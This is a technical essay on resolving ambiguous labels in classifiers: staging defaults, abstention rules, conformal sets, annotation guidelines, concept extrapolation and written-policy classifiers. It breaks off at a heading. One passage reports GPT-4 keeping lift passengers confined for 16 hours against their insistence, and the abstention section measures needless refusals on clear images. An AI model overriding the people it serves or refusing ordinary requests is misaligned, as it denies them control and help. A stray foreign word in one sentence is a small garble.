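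A doctor who is unsure of the correct category should select the lower one, according to UICC's *Frequently Asked Questions* (2025). If an ultrasound shows a spot on the liver that is suspicious but not definitely a metastasis, the doctor records M0 (no metastasis) rather than M1. That advice accompanied the eighth edition of the TNM staging system. UICC's *Publications and resources* recommends using the ninth edition from January 2026. British breast cancer guidance for that edition keeps the instruction that in case of doubt "the lower (i.e. less advanced) category should be chosen" (RCPath, *Appendix D TNM classification of tumours of the breast (UICC TNM 9)*). The AJCC has the same default, and the American College of Surgeons' *AJCC Staging Rules* confirms that the general rules of the AJCC's eighth edition also apply to the current Version 9.

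The rule of choosing the lower category is meant to keep records consistent, although that category is not always the likelier one and recording M0 for a suspicious spot is hardly the cautious choice. *AJCC 8th Staging Rules* (Gress, 2018), a set of slides for cancer registries, stresses consistent handling and the need to limit the effect of incomplete cases on data analysis. If one hospital recorded doubtful cases as M1 and another as M0, their survival figures for each stage would differ even if their patients and treatments were identical. The recorded category also need not determine treatment. *AJCC Staging Of Cancer*, the Kentucky Cancer Registry's guide to the AJCC rules, notes that physicians may have to make treatment decisions while the stage is uncertain.

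Gress allows the default only when the physician is undecided between two specific categories. A vague remark that a tumour is not advanced and is probably T1 or T2 does not qualify, and neither does a test result missing from the file. Registrars, who compile the data for research, may not use the default. Gress describes a stomach tumour that has reached the organ's outer lining, which makes it T4a. The radiologist cannot tell whether it has also grown into the colon, which would make it T4b. The physician records T4a, and the registrar records only T4. The labels differ because the physician has a patient to treat, while the registrar should not add unconfirmed detail to the statistics.

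*Cancer staging data collection using rules-based natural language processing for entity extraction* describes a program that follows a different rule when it derives stages from pathology reports. It sets unassessed categories to zero so that more cases can receive a stage. Suppose a woman has a T2 breast tumour, no known metastases and lymph nodes that no one has examined. The program assigns stage 2, while a registrar who follows Gress records the stage as unknown. However, some of the unexamined nodes will contain cancer, and the AJCC prohibits assigning the lower category when information is missing.

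The default also reverses when several labels are true at once. If a patient has several tumours of the same type in one organ, the rules in KCR take the highest T category and add a marker, as in "pT3(m)", to show later readers that the label covers more than one tumour. M0 on its own has no similar marker to show that the doctor was in doubt.

### Arbitrary conventions and random choice

Software often breaks ties by returning the tied label that comes first in the program's list. This is easy to implement and gives the same result every time, but the result depends on the order of the list. The zigzag is an exact tie under the orientation rule. If a programmer sorts the labels alphabetically, the program labels it horizontal in English but vertical in German, because *senkrecht* (vertical) precedes *waagerecht* (horizontal).

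Nearest-neighbour classifiers allow a less arbitrary convention. Such a classifier finds the k labelled examples most similar to a new input and chooses the most common label among them. An odd k prevents ties between two labels but not among three or more, since seven neighbours can split 3, 3 and 1. *Padding Ain't Enough* (Bushart and Rossow, 2019) uses this method on the size and timing of encrypted replies to address lookups to guess which website a person was visiting. If several labels tie for most common, its classifier picks the one with the closest example. If those distances are also equal, it returns no result.

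The tie-break takes into account how close each neighbour is, which the vote count ignores. With seven neighbours and this tie-break, the program identified 78.1% of 92,050 recorded visits, compared with 76.4% when it copied the label of the single closest example. Without the tie-break, voting would have done worse than the single neighbour. But the method almost never identified websites that produced three replies or fewer, because many of those sites leave identical traces, which no tie-breaking rule can separate.

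A program can also choose among the tied labels at random, which avoids favouring whichever label comes first. Some people also prefer random choice because they consider it fairer. However, it is harder to check, because no one can tell from a single output that the program broke the rule. The results are also not repeatable unless the program stores each draw or calculates it from the pixel values. Calculating it from the pixels gives identical files identical labels, but an invisible change to one pixel may change the label.

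### Rules based on costs

When one mistake is worse than another, a rule can take the costs into account. Suppose a classifier screens scans for cancer, p is the probability that a scan shows cancer, a is the cost of a false alarm and b is the cost of a miss. The label "positive" is wrong with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p)a. The label "negative" has an expected cost of pb. The positive label is cheaper when

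(1 − p)a < pb, which means p > a / (a + b)

If a false alarm has a loss of 1 and a miss has a loss of 9, the threshold is 1 / (1 + 9) = 0.1. Take 100 scans that each have a 20% probability of showing cancer. On average, calling them all positive causes 80 false alarms, for a loss of 80, while calling them all negative misses 20 cancers, for a loss of 180. The rule therefore returns "positive" for every scan, although "negative" is the more probable label. The tie moves from p = 0.5 to p = 0.1, where either label has an expected loss of 0.9.

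The same reasoning shows when a classifier should abstain, that is, return no label and pass the case on. Let every error cost 1 and every abstention cost c. If the most probable label has probability p, returning it has an expected cost of 1 − p. Abstaining is cheaper when

1 − p > c, which means p < 1 − c

Under Chow's rule, if asking a radiologist is a fifth as bad as making an error, the classifier should abstain whenever its top probability is below 0.8. With two labels, the top probability is never below 0.5, so abstaining is never worthwhile if it is at least half as bad as an error.

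Combining the two calculations gives two thresholds. With losses of 1 for a false alarm, 9 for a miss and 0.5 for an abstention, "positive" has the lowest expected loss when p is above 0.5, and "negative" does when p is below 0.5 / 9, or about 0.056. Between these values, the case goes to a radiologist. A scan with a 10% probability of cancer is therefore a much better candidate for review than one with a 50% probability, where abstaining and returning "positive" have the same expected loss.

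These thresholds require probabilities that match how often the label is correct, and a network's scores may not. Someone also has to put numbers on the costs. *Least Ambiguous Set-Valued Classifiers with Bounded Error Levels* (Sadinle, Lei and Wasserman, 2016) objects that a cost of abstaining often has no direct practical meaning and may be hard to choose. The formulas also assume that one of the labels is wrong, which may not be true of an ambiguous input. If the standard accepts both labels for a zigzag, neither is an error, and abstaining gains nothing. If someone later decides that zigzags count as horizontal, the probability that each label is correct changes, even though the image is the same.

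A classifier can abstain based on a property of the input instead of a probability. In one of their tests, Bushart and Rossow refused to classify any visit with six or fewer items in its trace, because their classifier had identified fewer than 20% of such traces in an earlier test. This excluded 4,285 visits, or 4.7%. Anyone can check this condition by counting the items, without relying on the classifier's confidence. Developers can also train a model to abstain, in which case the model learns the condition.

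### Returning several labels

A set-valued classifier returns every label that it considers plausible. For the zigzag, it might return both "vertical" and "horizontal". Sadinle and colleagues look for the classifier that returns the fewest labels on average while still including the true one often enough. If H(x) is the set of labels for input x and Y is the true label, the requirement is

P(Y ∈ H(X)) ≥ 1 − α

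The probability on the left is the coverage, and α is the share of inputs for which the user will accept losing the true label. Sadinle and colleagues prove that, if the true probabilities are known, the best method is to return every label whose probability is at least some threshold t, chosen to give the required coverage. If three labels have probabilities of 0.55, 0.40 and 0.05 and t is 0.3, the classifier returns the first two. On this view, abstaining is the special case of returning every label.

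The best classifier can also return an empty set. If t is 0.6 and two labels have a probability of 0.5 each, neither reaches the threshold. An input that is unlike every class may also get an empty set, so a user who receives one cannot tell whether two labels fit equally well or none fits at all. Sadinle and colleagues offer two remedies. The simpler one replaces the empty set with the answer of an ordinary single-label classifier, which brings back implicit resolution for these inputs. The other, which they recommend for finding ambiguous inputs, lowers the thresholds step by step until every input has at least one label. Both remedies also give a label to an image without a line, for which the empty set was the right answer.

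Conformal prediction chooses the threshold without assuming that a network's scores are true probabilities. Suppose a developer wants 90% coverage and has 99 labelled examples not used in training. The developer records the network's score for each example's correct label and uses the tenth lowest score as the threshold. For a new input from the same source, the correct label's score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places when ranked with the other 99. It falls below the threshold only if it takes one of the lowest ten places, so the set contains the correct label with a probability of at least 90%. A poor network also meets this guarantee, by returning larger sets.

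The guarantee holds only on average over inputs. If a tenth of all inputs are ambiguous, a classifier can reach 90% coverage by including the correct label for every clear input and omitting it for every ambiguous one. Similarly, when 95% of inputs belong to one class, a classifier that returns only that class has 95% coverage but never includes the correct label for the other inputs. Sadinle and colleagues therefore also derive classifiers with a separate guarantee for each class. They cite a proof that, for continuous inputs and without assumptions about the data, only a classifier that always returns every label can guarantee coverage for each individual input.

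Sadinle and colleagues also assume that every input truly belongs to exactly one class. When people dispute the true label, the guarantee holds for whatever label the developer recorded. Suppose 60% of annotators call a type of zigzag vertical, 40% call it horizontal, and the developer records the majority label. A classifier that returns only "vertical" then always includes the recorded label, but it includes a randomly chosen annotator's answer only 60% of the time. If the developer instead records one random annotator's answer for each image, the guarantee applies to those answers, and reaching 90% on these zigzags requires returning both labels for most of them. Neither way of recording labels shows which annotators use the word "vertical" correctly.

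The set also means something different when several labels are correct at once. If a classifier returns two species for a blurred photograph of a snake, the set means that the animal is one or the other. But if a photograph shows a desk, "monitor" and "keyboard" are both correct, and a developer has to decide whether to guarantee that the set contains at least one valid label or all of them.

### How tie-breaking changes reported results

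Researchers also need a tie-breaking rule when they test a classifier, and the choice of rule can change the measured accuracy. In the earlier example, two models are each 95% accurate and never make a mistake on the same input. When they vote on 1,000 inputs, they tie on 100, and one of the two tied labels is always correct.

| Treatment of a tied vote | Accuracy of the pair |
|---|---|
| The correct label wins | 100% |
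| The program picks one of the two at random | 95% on average |
| The tie counts as an error | 90% |

With the lowest-index convention, the result could be anything from 90% to 100%, depending on how the list orders the labels.

Published work uses conventions from both ends of this table. In *Deep Learning Through the Lens of Example Difficulty*, Baldock, Maennel and Neyshabur (2021) trained hundreds of networks and compared each network's answers with the majority's. When the vote was tied, they chose the correct label if it was among the tied labels, and otherwise the lowest index. They used this rule because it was easy to implement, and are confident it did not affect their overall results. This is plausible because exact ties should be much rarer with many voters than with two. But no system in use could follow this rule, because applying it requires the correct answer.

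In *Robustness Verification for Classifier Ensembles*, Gross, Jansen and colleagues (2020) instead leave the label undefined when the highest scores are equal and count the input as misclassified. They aim to prove that no attack within certain limits can succeed, and such a proof should not depend on a lucky tie-break. In the line task with this convention, an attacker succeeds by darkening a vertical image just enough to cause a tie under the brightness rule. If the program returned "vertical" for ties, the attacker would have to darken the image slightly more.

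Ties can distort results far more in tests that rank many candidates. A knowledge graph is a database of facts such as "Paris is the capital of France". To test a model that fills in the graph's missing facts, researchers hide one part of a fact and check how high the model ranks the right answer. A broken model might give all 1,000 candidates the same score. If the test program places the right answer first among tied candidates, the model looks perfect. If the program places the right answer last, its rank is 1,000. If the program orders tied candidates at random, the right answer's average rank is 500.5.

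Reported accuracy also depends on how abstentions are counted. A classifier that answers 60 of 100 inputs and gets 57 right is 95% accurate on the inputs it answered, but only 57% accurate on all inputs. Bushart and Rossow state that they left the short traces out of both their successes and their false identifications. A reader who missed this would overestimate how many visits an eavesdropper could identify.

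### Where explicit rules fail

Some cases meet no rule's condition. If a patient has cancer in the liver that spread from either the lung or the colon, KCR requires the registrar to leave the case without a stage, because lung and colon cancer have different staging tables and there is no lower category to fall back on. The customs rules avoid a similar gap by having officers classify some items separately. For example, a gift box with a bottle of wine and a bottle of spirits does not count as a set under the rule, so each bottle gets its own classification. A classifier that must return one label cannot split its input this way.

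Vague conditions such as "doubt" and "essential character" cover more cases, but two people may apply them differently. An experienced radiologist may see a definite metastasis where a beginner sees a suspicious spot, so one classifies the scan as M1 and the other as M0, although both follow the rule. Disputes about what a written rule means are also a problem for language models.

Exact conditions avoid this only if everyone uses the same ones. In breast cancer, T1b tumours measure up to 10 mm, and T1c tumours measure more than 10 mm and up to 20 mm. The UICC does not allow rounding, so a 10.3 mm tumour is T1c. The AJCC rounds the size to 10 mm, so the same tumour is T1b. RCPath tells British pathologists to use the UICC categories rather than the AJCC's, but it also recommends rounding to the nearest millimetre when a tumour is close to a limit, which again gives T1b. The default for doubtful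 cases does not resolve this conflict, because a pathologist following any one of these rules has no doubt about the category.

An exact condition can also produce a clearly bad answer. If one pixel of a vertical line fades from 1 to 0.49, the column is no longer fully bright, and the full-line rule returns "horizontal" even though the image still looks vertical. Lowering the limit to 0.4 would fix this image, but a pixel at 0.39 would cause the same problem. Allowing one dim pixel per line would help more, but it would make the rule longer and create new borderline cases.

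New evidence can cast doubt on a rule that once looked reasonable. For most cancers in the abdomen, UICC counts cancer cells in fluid washed from the abdominal cavity as M1, even if the surgeon sees no metastases. Newer data suggest that doctors may have overestimated how much these cells worsen a patient's outlook. UICC has kept the rule but recommends writing "M1(cy+)" when the cells are the only reason for the label. Researchers can then analyse these patients separately, and if the rule changes, registries can find the records to relabel.

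## Training a model to follow a chosen standard

Many standards depend on judgements such as "hateful" or "suspicious", which nobody knows how to turn into conditions a program can check. Developers therefore teach these standards to a model through labelled examples. The model then has to apply them to inputs that nobody labelled, and it may not do so as intended.

### How far one label reaches

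Suppose a developer adds image A, the vertical line on the dark background, to the line task's training data and labels it "vertical". Its pixels add up to 4.5, the same total as a horizontal training image, so no rule that uses only the total can fit both labels. The label also excludes every mixture of the brightness and orientation rules in which brightness outweighs orientation on this image.

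Labelling image C, the vertical line over shading, would help much less, even though the brightness rule ties on it. Its pixels add up to 5, so a brightness rule with a slightly lower threshold would fit the new label. The most informative image to label is one on which two plausible rules give different answers, and this may not be the image the current model is least certain about.

Labelling the zigzag "horizontal" is a decision about how to use the word, and it is unclear how far that decision extends. Consider the zigzag's mirror image:

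```
0 0 0 1 1
0 0 1 1 0
0 1 1 0 0
1 1 0 0 0
1 0 0 0 0
```

A reasonable standard would treat the two zigzags alike, but a rule can fit the twelve labels collected so far without doing so. Both the full-line rule and the first-step rule fit all twelve, yet they disagree on the mirror image. The full-line rule labels it "horizontal" because the image contains no complete line. The first-step rule labels it "vertical" because it checks the pixel below the first bright one before the pixel to the right.

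A classifier that copies the label of the most similar training image also returns "vertical". The two zigzags differ in 14 pixels, so the sum of squared differences between them is 14, while the sum for the nearest vertical training image is only 9.85. The decision about the first zigzag therefore has no effect on how this classifier labels the second. The developer could add both mirror images and the half-turned version, which would cover all four zigzags of this shape, but the same problem would arise with a zigzag that has longer steps.

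### Asking annotators for an opinion or a ruling

A model can learn a standard from labels only if the people who assign them follow that standard. In *Two Contrasting Data Annotation Paradigms for Subjective NLP Tasks*, Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues (2021) distinguish two ways of instructing annotators. In descriptive annotation, annotators give their own views, which is what a researcher needs to study how opinions about hate speech differ. In prescriptive annotation, they all apply a single view set out in written guidelines, which is what a social media company needs to enforce its own policy. Röttger and colleagues argue that the creators of most language datasets had chosen neither approach, so the labels neither recorded the range of opinion nor applied one view consistently.

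An experiment comparing the two approaches randomly assigned 60 annotators to three groups of 20. Everyone labelled the same 200 Twitter posts as hateful or not hateful, but each group had different instructions.

| Instructions | Average agreement | Fleiss' kappa |
|---|---|---|
| "Do you personally feel this post is hateful?" | 73.9% | 0.20 |
| "Does this post meet the criteria for hate speech?", with detailed guidelines | 93.7% | 0.78 |
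| The same question about criteria, with only a short definition | 72.5% | 0.15 |

Fleiss' kappa corrects for chance agreement. It equals (P − C) / (1 − C), where P is the observed agreement and C is the agreement expected by chance. The figures for the first group imply a C of about 67%, so its observed agreement of 73.9% was only slightly better than chance.

The short definition did not help. The annotators who received it disagreed about much the same posts as those who gave their own view, which suggests that they still used their personal judgement. In the line task, "a vertical line runs up and down" would be a similar definition, because it doesn't determine how to classify the zigzag. The rule "if no column is bright from top to bottom, answer horizontal" would determine the answer.

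Guidelines cannot cover every case, and Röttger and colleagues acknowledge that annotators must use their own judgement where there are gaps. Disagreement under a guideline is useful because it means that either someone misapplied the guideline or it needs another rule. Under descriptive annotation, the same disagreement could be a real difference of opinion or a careless click. The experiment measured agreement among people. It did not train a model on their labels or test the guidelines on a kind of post that their writers had not anticipated.

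*Let Guidelines Guide You* (2024) points out that annotators normally do not record which guideline they relied on for each label. It found only one earlier method, for detecting antisemitism, that required them to. The paper proposes storing the relevant guidelines with each label. If the developer of the line task later changed the default for zigzags, this record would show which images labelled "horizontal" needed a new label and which contained a horizontal line.

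### Training on the whole range of answers

When several annotators label the same input, developers usually keep only the most common label. They can instead train the model on the label distribution, the share of annotators who chose each label. Peterson, Battleday and colleagues did this in *Human uncertainty makes classification more robust* (2019), using CIFAR-10, a set of small colour photographs in ten categories such as cat, deer and ship. The photographs are only 32 by 32 pixels, so people often disagree about what they show.

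The team recruited 2,571 people online, and each person chose one of the ten labels for each of 200 photographs. The order of the labels varied between people, and every twentieth photograph was an obvious one that served as an attention check. After excluding 14 people who failed too many checks, the team had 511,400 judgements of 10,000 photographs, or about 51 for each, and named this dataset CIFAR-10H. About 30% of the photographs accounted for most of the disagreement.

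Ordinary training penalises a network according to the probability it gives to a single correct label. Peterson and colleagues used the human shares as the target:

loss = −Σ p_human(c) log p_model(c)

The sum runs over the labels c. If 60% of people call a zigzag vertical and 40% call it horizontal, the loss is lowest, at 0.67, when the network gives "vertical" a probability of 0.6. If the network gives it 0.99, the loss is 1.85. If the developer had recorded only the majority answer, the loss would keep falling as the probability approached 1, and the network would learn to give "vertical" a probability close to 1 even though 40% of people disagree.

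Peterson and colleagues trained eight convolutional network designs on 9,000 photographs at a time, once with the official labels and once with the human distributions. Training on the human distributions raised average accuracy on other CIFAR-10 photographs from 83.5% to 84.5%. It raised accuracy on a more distant test set, which counted gazelles as deer and zebras as horses, from 49.4% to 51.4%. The predicted probabilities improved more. Their loss against the official labels fell from 0.7 to 0.5 on CIFAR-10 and from 2.9 to 1.8 on the distant set. The networks trained on human distributions were much less confident when they were wrong and only slightly less confident when they were right.

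Any training target that spreads probability over several labels might have this effect, so the team also compared alternatives on networks already trained on 50,000 photographs. For the network design VGG, the loss against human answers to new photographs was 0.54 after further training on official labels. It was 0.47 with *mixup*, which blends pairs of photographs and their labels, and 0.42 when every photograph in a category had the same average distribution of human answers. It fell to 0.34 when each photograph had its own distribution, so the network learned something about which individual photographs people find doubtful.

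The evidence for robustness is weaker than the paper's title suggests. After a simple one-step adversarial attack, five of the eight networks were more accurate when trained on human label distributions than on official labels, two were less accurate and one was unchanged. The largest gain was from 17% to 29%. A stronger attack that repeats these steps reduced accuracy to 0% for networks trained on official labels and 1% for those trained on human distributions, though the loss of the第二 group rose more slowly. Training on human label distributions makes a network's scores more informative, but it does not protect the network against strong attacks.

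A label distribution records that people disagreed, but it does not choose a label. A network that has learned a 60–40 split for zigzags still returns "vertical" every time, because that label has the highest score. The network therefore follows majority rule, a standard the developer may never have chosen. The split also does not show why people disagreed. Everyone may find the image difficult, or two groups may use "vertical" in different but consistent ways.

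The networks were tested on new photographs but not on new kinds of ambiguity. The comparison with human answers used photographs from the same low-resolution collection. On the distant test set, the networks had to match one official label for each photograph, and the researchers decided whether a zebra counts as a horse.

### Learning several rules and asking which was meant

When cues conflict, collecting more labels for the training images does not show which cue the model should follow, because everyone labels those images the same way. In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, Lee, Yao and Finn (2022) train a model to learn several rules that fit those labels, then determine which rule people intended. Their running example is a classifier trained on images of cows on grass and camels on sand. It could learn to recognise either the animal or the background, and the label for a single image of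 a cow in a desert would show which was intended.

Their method, DivDis, needs a second set of images that includes such conflicts but has no labels. It has four steps:

1. Build a network with a shared body and several output heads, each of which gives its own answer.
2. Train every head to label the original training images correctly.
3. At the same time, train the heads to give statistically independent answers on the unlabelled images.
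4. Find the unlabelled images on which the heads differ most, ask a person to label a few of them, and keep the head that gets the most right.

In the third step, the method minimises the mutual information between each pair of heads, which measures how much one head's answer reveals about the other's:

I = Σ p(a, b) log₂ [p(a, b) / (p(a) p(b))]

Here p(a, b) is the share of unlabelled images to which one head gives answer a and the other gives answer b. Suppose the line task has 20 unlabelled images, showing each of the ten lines on both the bright and the dark background. If both heads use brightness, they always agree, and I is one bit. If one uses brightness and the other orientation, each of the four combinations of answers occurs five times, and I is zero. If one head always gives the opposite answer to the other, I is again one bit, so DivDis penalises that pair too, whereas simply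 rewarding disagreement would encourage it. Another term prevents a head from giving every unlabelled image the same label.

The person in the fourth step might label image A "vertical", which selects the orientation head. That label also determines how the classifier treats every other vertical line on a dark background. The zigzag remains ambiguous because the orientation rule scores it as a tie.

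Lee and colleagues tested DivDis on photographs of land birds and water birds, keeping only training images in which the background matched the bird. On the combination of bird and background that each method handled worst, an ordinary pair of networks reached 34.8% accuracy and DivDis reached 82.4%. With four new labels, DivDis outperformed two methods that used 128 new labels to adjust a trained network. Another test used images that combined a handwritten digit with a photograph of a vehicle, and one new label was enough to choose the better of two heads. A person could also choose without any new label from a map of the pixels each head relied on, since one head used the digit and the other used the photograph.

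Later work found that DivDis depends heavily on the share of unlabelled images in which the cues conflict. Benoit, Jiang and colleagues (2023) varied this share in *Unraveling the Key Components of OOD Generalization via Diversification* and found that DivDis worked best when the cues conflicted in half of the images. D-BAT, a similar method that rewards disagreement on every unlabelled image, worked best when they conflicted in all of them. At other shares, accuracy dropped by up to 30 percentage points. Choosing the second-best network design or pretraining method lowered accuracy by up to 20 points, and using more than two heads brought no meaningful improvement.

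DivDis has trouble when conflicts are rare. If only two of the 20 unlabelled line images contain a conflict, the brightness and orientation heads agree on the other 18, and the formula gives a mutual information, I, of 0.53 bits. DivDis therefore penalises the correct pair of rules and favours pairs that disagree more often.

### Concept extrapolation and the HappyFaces benchmark

The company Aligned AI built a test for cases where conflicts are rare. Its *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* uses pictures of faces with a word written across them. In the labelled pictures, smiling faces always carry the word "HAPPY" and unsmiling faces always carry "SAD". The unlabelled pictures also include smiling faces marked "SAD" and unsmiling faces marked "HAPPY". An algorithm must use these pictures to produce two classifiers, one that recognises the expression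 and one that reads the word.

The mix rate is the share of unlabelled pictures in which face and word conflict. A low mix rate makes the task harder because fewer pictures show that there are two cues. The final test uses all four combinations of face and word equally often. An algorithm that learned to read the word twice would score 100% on words and 50% on expressions, an average of 75%, so only results above 75% count as progress. *Benchmark for successful concept extrapolation/avoiding goal misgeneralization* reports a best score of 92.5% at a mix rate of 10%, and an average of 90.3% over mix rates from 0% to 30%.

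Concept extrapolation is the problem of applying a human concept in situations where the cues that used to accompany it no longer occur together. In the approach behind the benchmark, the algorithm first generates the possible interpretations and then asks a person once which was intended. For example, the right label for a smiling face marked "SAD" could be "happy" or "sad", depending on whether the developer wanted a program that reads expressions or one that reads text.

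*ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement* (Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues, 2025) develops the idea further with a method, ACE, that pushes two heads apart only on the unlabelled images where they are already most likely to disagree. The user sets a minimum mix rate r, which determines how many of the N images ACE selects. With 20 line images and a minimum of 10%, it selects 20 × 0.1 = 2 images and trains the heads to give confident, opposite answers on them. The heads are free to agree on the other 18, so ACE, unlike DivDis, does not penalise the correct pair of rules.

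The minimum still has to suit the data. Daniels and colleagues compared the methods on six sets of images and text at mix rates from 10% to 100%. With the minimum set at 10%, ACE was the best method at an actual rate of 10% but got worse as the rate rose. With a minimum of 50%, it was best at rates of 50% and above and did poorly below that. The researchers matched each head to a concept using the true labels, so these results measure whether the method found the concepts but not whether a person could then pick the right one.

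Readers of the HappyFaces post objected that the benchmark builds in knowledge of the cues. One commenter called it a clustering problem, in which an algorithm could sort the pictures into four groups and combine the groups in two ways. Another asked how to stop entrants from cropping the pictures so that one classifier saw only the face and the other only the word. The reply was that entrants should not do this because it would use their own knowledge of the cues. The first commenter added that using such knowledge would be cheating in a benchmark but is expected in safety engineering. Aligned AI answered that the benchmark was a toy model of a tool for engineers who monitor a system in use.

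The objection is valid insofar as it limits what the scores show. The benchmark always uses two cues, both of which mean something to people. Developers often can't count on either condition. In the maze study, for example, the cues that mattered were the red and green values of yellow pixels.

None of these experiments tests a kind of conflict that was missing from training. The unlabelled images must contain the conflict, because the methods learn from it. A classifier that has learned to separate faces from words has not learned how to resolve a new conflict, such as a smiling face with tears. Daniels and colleagues also define a human concept as a function that gives every input a label, but the zigzag has no label until someone decides on one.

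### Teaching a model to abstain

A standard can also require the model to withhold an answer when an image is unclear. In *HumblePRM*, Reddy, Yang and Zhai (2026) tried to teach vision-language models to do this. They call an image ambiguous if it has at least two plausible readings that require different responses, one of them unsafe, and nothing visible shows which is correct. An example is a pile of unmarked capsules that could be vitamins or illegal drugs, with the question "How should I store this long term?"

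The researchers found no large collection of such images, so they generated one. They used templates for ten categories, including substances, medical scans and staged violence, to produce scene descriptions, and rotated among three image generators to draw them. Language models wrote the questions, and the researchers removed the word "safely" so that it could not serve as a cue for abstaining.

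Reddy and colleagues also had language models write 3,000 worked answers, each in three steps: describe the image, judge whether the description supports a conclusion, and respond. In half of the answers, they had the models introduce an error into one step. For example, the description might call a prop gun real, or the model might describe the image accurately but then show unjustified confidence. They then trained a small model, HumblePRM, to grade each step separately. For comparison, they trained a second grader on the same answers to grade only the final response.

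The model, Qwen 3.5 2B, first learned the three-step format from 1,000 worked answers. It then practised on 2,500 image and question pairs, 875 of them ambiguous, writing four answers to each. Reinforcement learning made answers with higher grades more likely. The team repeated the procedure with the larger Gemma 4 E4B. They tested both models on 1,200 questions about clear images and 931 about ambiguous ones. On the ambiguous images, an answer counted as correct only if the model declined because the image was unclear, so a confident refusal counted as a mistake.

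| Model and training | Correct on clear images | Correct on ambiguous images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before this training | 47.4% | 48.7% |
| Qwen, final response graded | 54.7% | 48.3% |
| Qwen, every step graded | 54.1% | 61.6% |
| Gemma, before this training | 60.1% | 59.0% |
| Gemma, final response graded | 62.6% | 55.4% |
| Gemma, every step graded | 63.2% | 63.6% |

Grading every step made little difference on clear images but improved both models on ambiguous ones. The researchers think this is because a grade for the final response alone can't show whether a model misread the image or read it correctly and then gave a response that didn't reflect its uncertainty.

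A model could also improve on ambiguous images by abstaining more often in general. To check for this, Reddy and colleagues rescored the answers with different criteria and compared how often the models abstained on ambiguous images and on clear, safe ones.

| Model and training | Abstained on ambiguous images | Abstained on clear, safe images |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen, before this training | 21.8% | 0.3% |
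| Qwen, final response graded | 72.5% | 11.7% |
| Qwen, every step graded | 91.1% | 4.8% |
| Gemma, before this training | 12.1% | 0.2% |
| Gemma, final response graded | 28.5% | 1.3% |
| Gemma, every step graded | 38.8% | 1.8% |

The share of abstentions that are needless depends on how common ambiguous images are. Suppose 50 of 1,000 images are ambiguous and the rest are clear and safe. Qwen with every step graded would abstain on about 46 of the ambiguous images and 46 of the clear ones, so half of its abstentions would be needless. With only the final response graded, it would abstain on about 36 ambiguous images and 111 clear ones. Whether either result is acceptable depends on how harmful errors and abstentions are, as in Chow's rule.

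The fully trained Gemma model handled 63.6% of the ambiguous images correctly under the first set of criteria and abstained on 38.8% under the second. The rates under the second set seem to leave out answers that failed for other reasons, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a gap this large makes it hard to say how often the model recognises ambiguity. The language model that scored the answers in both cases was also one of the three models that had selected the ambiguous test images by unanimous vote, and no human checked the selection or the scores. The researchers trained each version only once, so the smaller differences, such as Gemma's gain from 59.0% to 63.6%, may partly reflect chance.

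HumblePRM nevertheless had a better test of transfer than the other methods. The ambiguous test images came from an existing benchmark whose makers had used an early image generator to illustrate harmful phrases, so the images were ambiguous by accident. That benchmark sorts its images by type of harm, such as fraud or malware, whereas the training images were sorted by what made them unclear. The trained models therefore abstained on images produced by a different process from the one behind their training images. However, some sources of doubt probably occur in both sets, and every ambiguous image requires the same decision about whether it is safe to help. The study does not test harmless ambiguity, such as a zigzag that could take either label or a desk with several objects to name.

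## Language models that apply written rules

A developer can also skip the labelled examples and put written rules in a language model's prompt each time it classifies something. For the line task, a vision-language model's prompt could contain the full-line rule and the image. The developer could still change the default for zigzags without retraining.

Companies use this approach to screen posts, pictures and chatbot conversations. OpenAI built gpt-oss-safeguard to work this way. *CourtGuard* (2026) describes the model's prompt as having one part for the detailed policy and another for the content to judge. Each policy for the text classifier in *CoPE* (2025) defines a type of harm, specifies what counts as a violation, lists exceptions and gives borderline examples.

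A written policy makes the standard explicit, but the model's training still determines how it interprets the words. A program that applies the full-line rule counts a pixel as bright if its value is above 0.5. A model that reads "fully bright column" without that number has to apply some threshold of its own, and two models may apply different ones. A rule has interpretive ambiguity when reasonable readers can apply it to the same case and reach different answers. The model's answer in such a case is an implicit resolution, like an ordinary classifier's label for the zigzag.

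In *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence*, He, Nadeem and colleagues (2025) gave GPT-4 Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, the first of which forbids a robot to injure people or let them come to harm. In the scenario, GPT-4 operated a lift during a deadly epidemic and lockdown, and two passengers insisted on going to the lobby. GPT-4 kept the doors closed for their safety, even 16 hours later, when one of them was crying. The law's wording does not settle whether locking people in is a harm, or whether that harm outweighs the risk of infection.

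### Five judges and 56 rules

To measure how often readings differ, He and colleagues adapted 56 rules from Anthropic's 2023 constitution for its chatbot Claude. They randomly sampled 5,000 conversations from WildChat, a collection of real exchanges between people and chatbots. Five open models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families then judged, yes or no, whether the chatbot's reply complied with a given rule. The models applied all 56 rules to 1,000 of the conversations and the five most disputed rules to all 5,000.

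The measure of disagreement is entropy. If p(y) is the share of judges who give the answer y, the entropy for one conversation is

H = −Σ p(y) log₂ p(y)

For five judges there are three possibilities:

- a 5–0 split gives −1 × log₂ 1 = 0;
- a 4–1 split gives −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2 = 0.26 + 0.46 = 0.72;
- a 3–2 split gives −0.6 log₂ 0.6 − 0.4 log₂ 0.4 = 0.44 + 0.53 = 0.97.

On 20 of the 56 rules, the judges disagreed in more than half of the conversations. On two rules, they disagreed in more than 85%. One of these requires a reply to "clearly recognize a right to universal equality" and protection against discrimination (94%), and the other requires it to show a desire solely for humanity's benefit (86%). The average entropy for the equality rule was 0.81. Unanimous cases add nothing to this average, so a little over half of the disputed conversations must have split 3–2, which means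 that a single unusual judge cannot explain the disagreement.

A more likely explanation is that most conversations have nothing to do with equality. If the chatbot supplies a pancake recipe, it breaks the rule as literally written, because the recipe recognises no rights, but it does nothing the rule was meant to prevent. He et al. point out that the usual methods of training on such principles include no step for checking whether a principle applies to the case.

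Anthropic wrote its principles to compare two replies, for example by asking which one "most supports and encourages freedom, equality, and a sense of brotherhood". In their adaptation, He and colleagues turned these comparisons into requirements that each reply must meet on its own. A pancake recipe can be the better of two replies without meeting such a requirement, so the figures probably overstate how unclear the principles are in their original use.

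### Prescribing an interpretation

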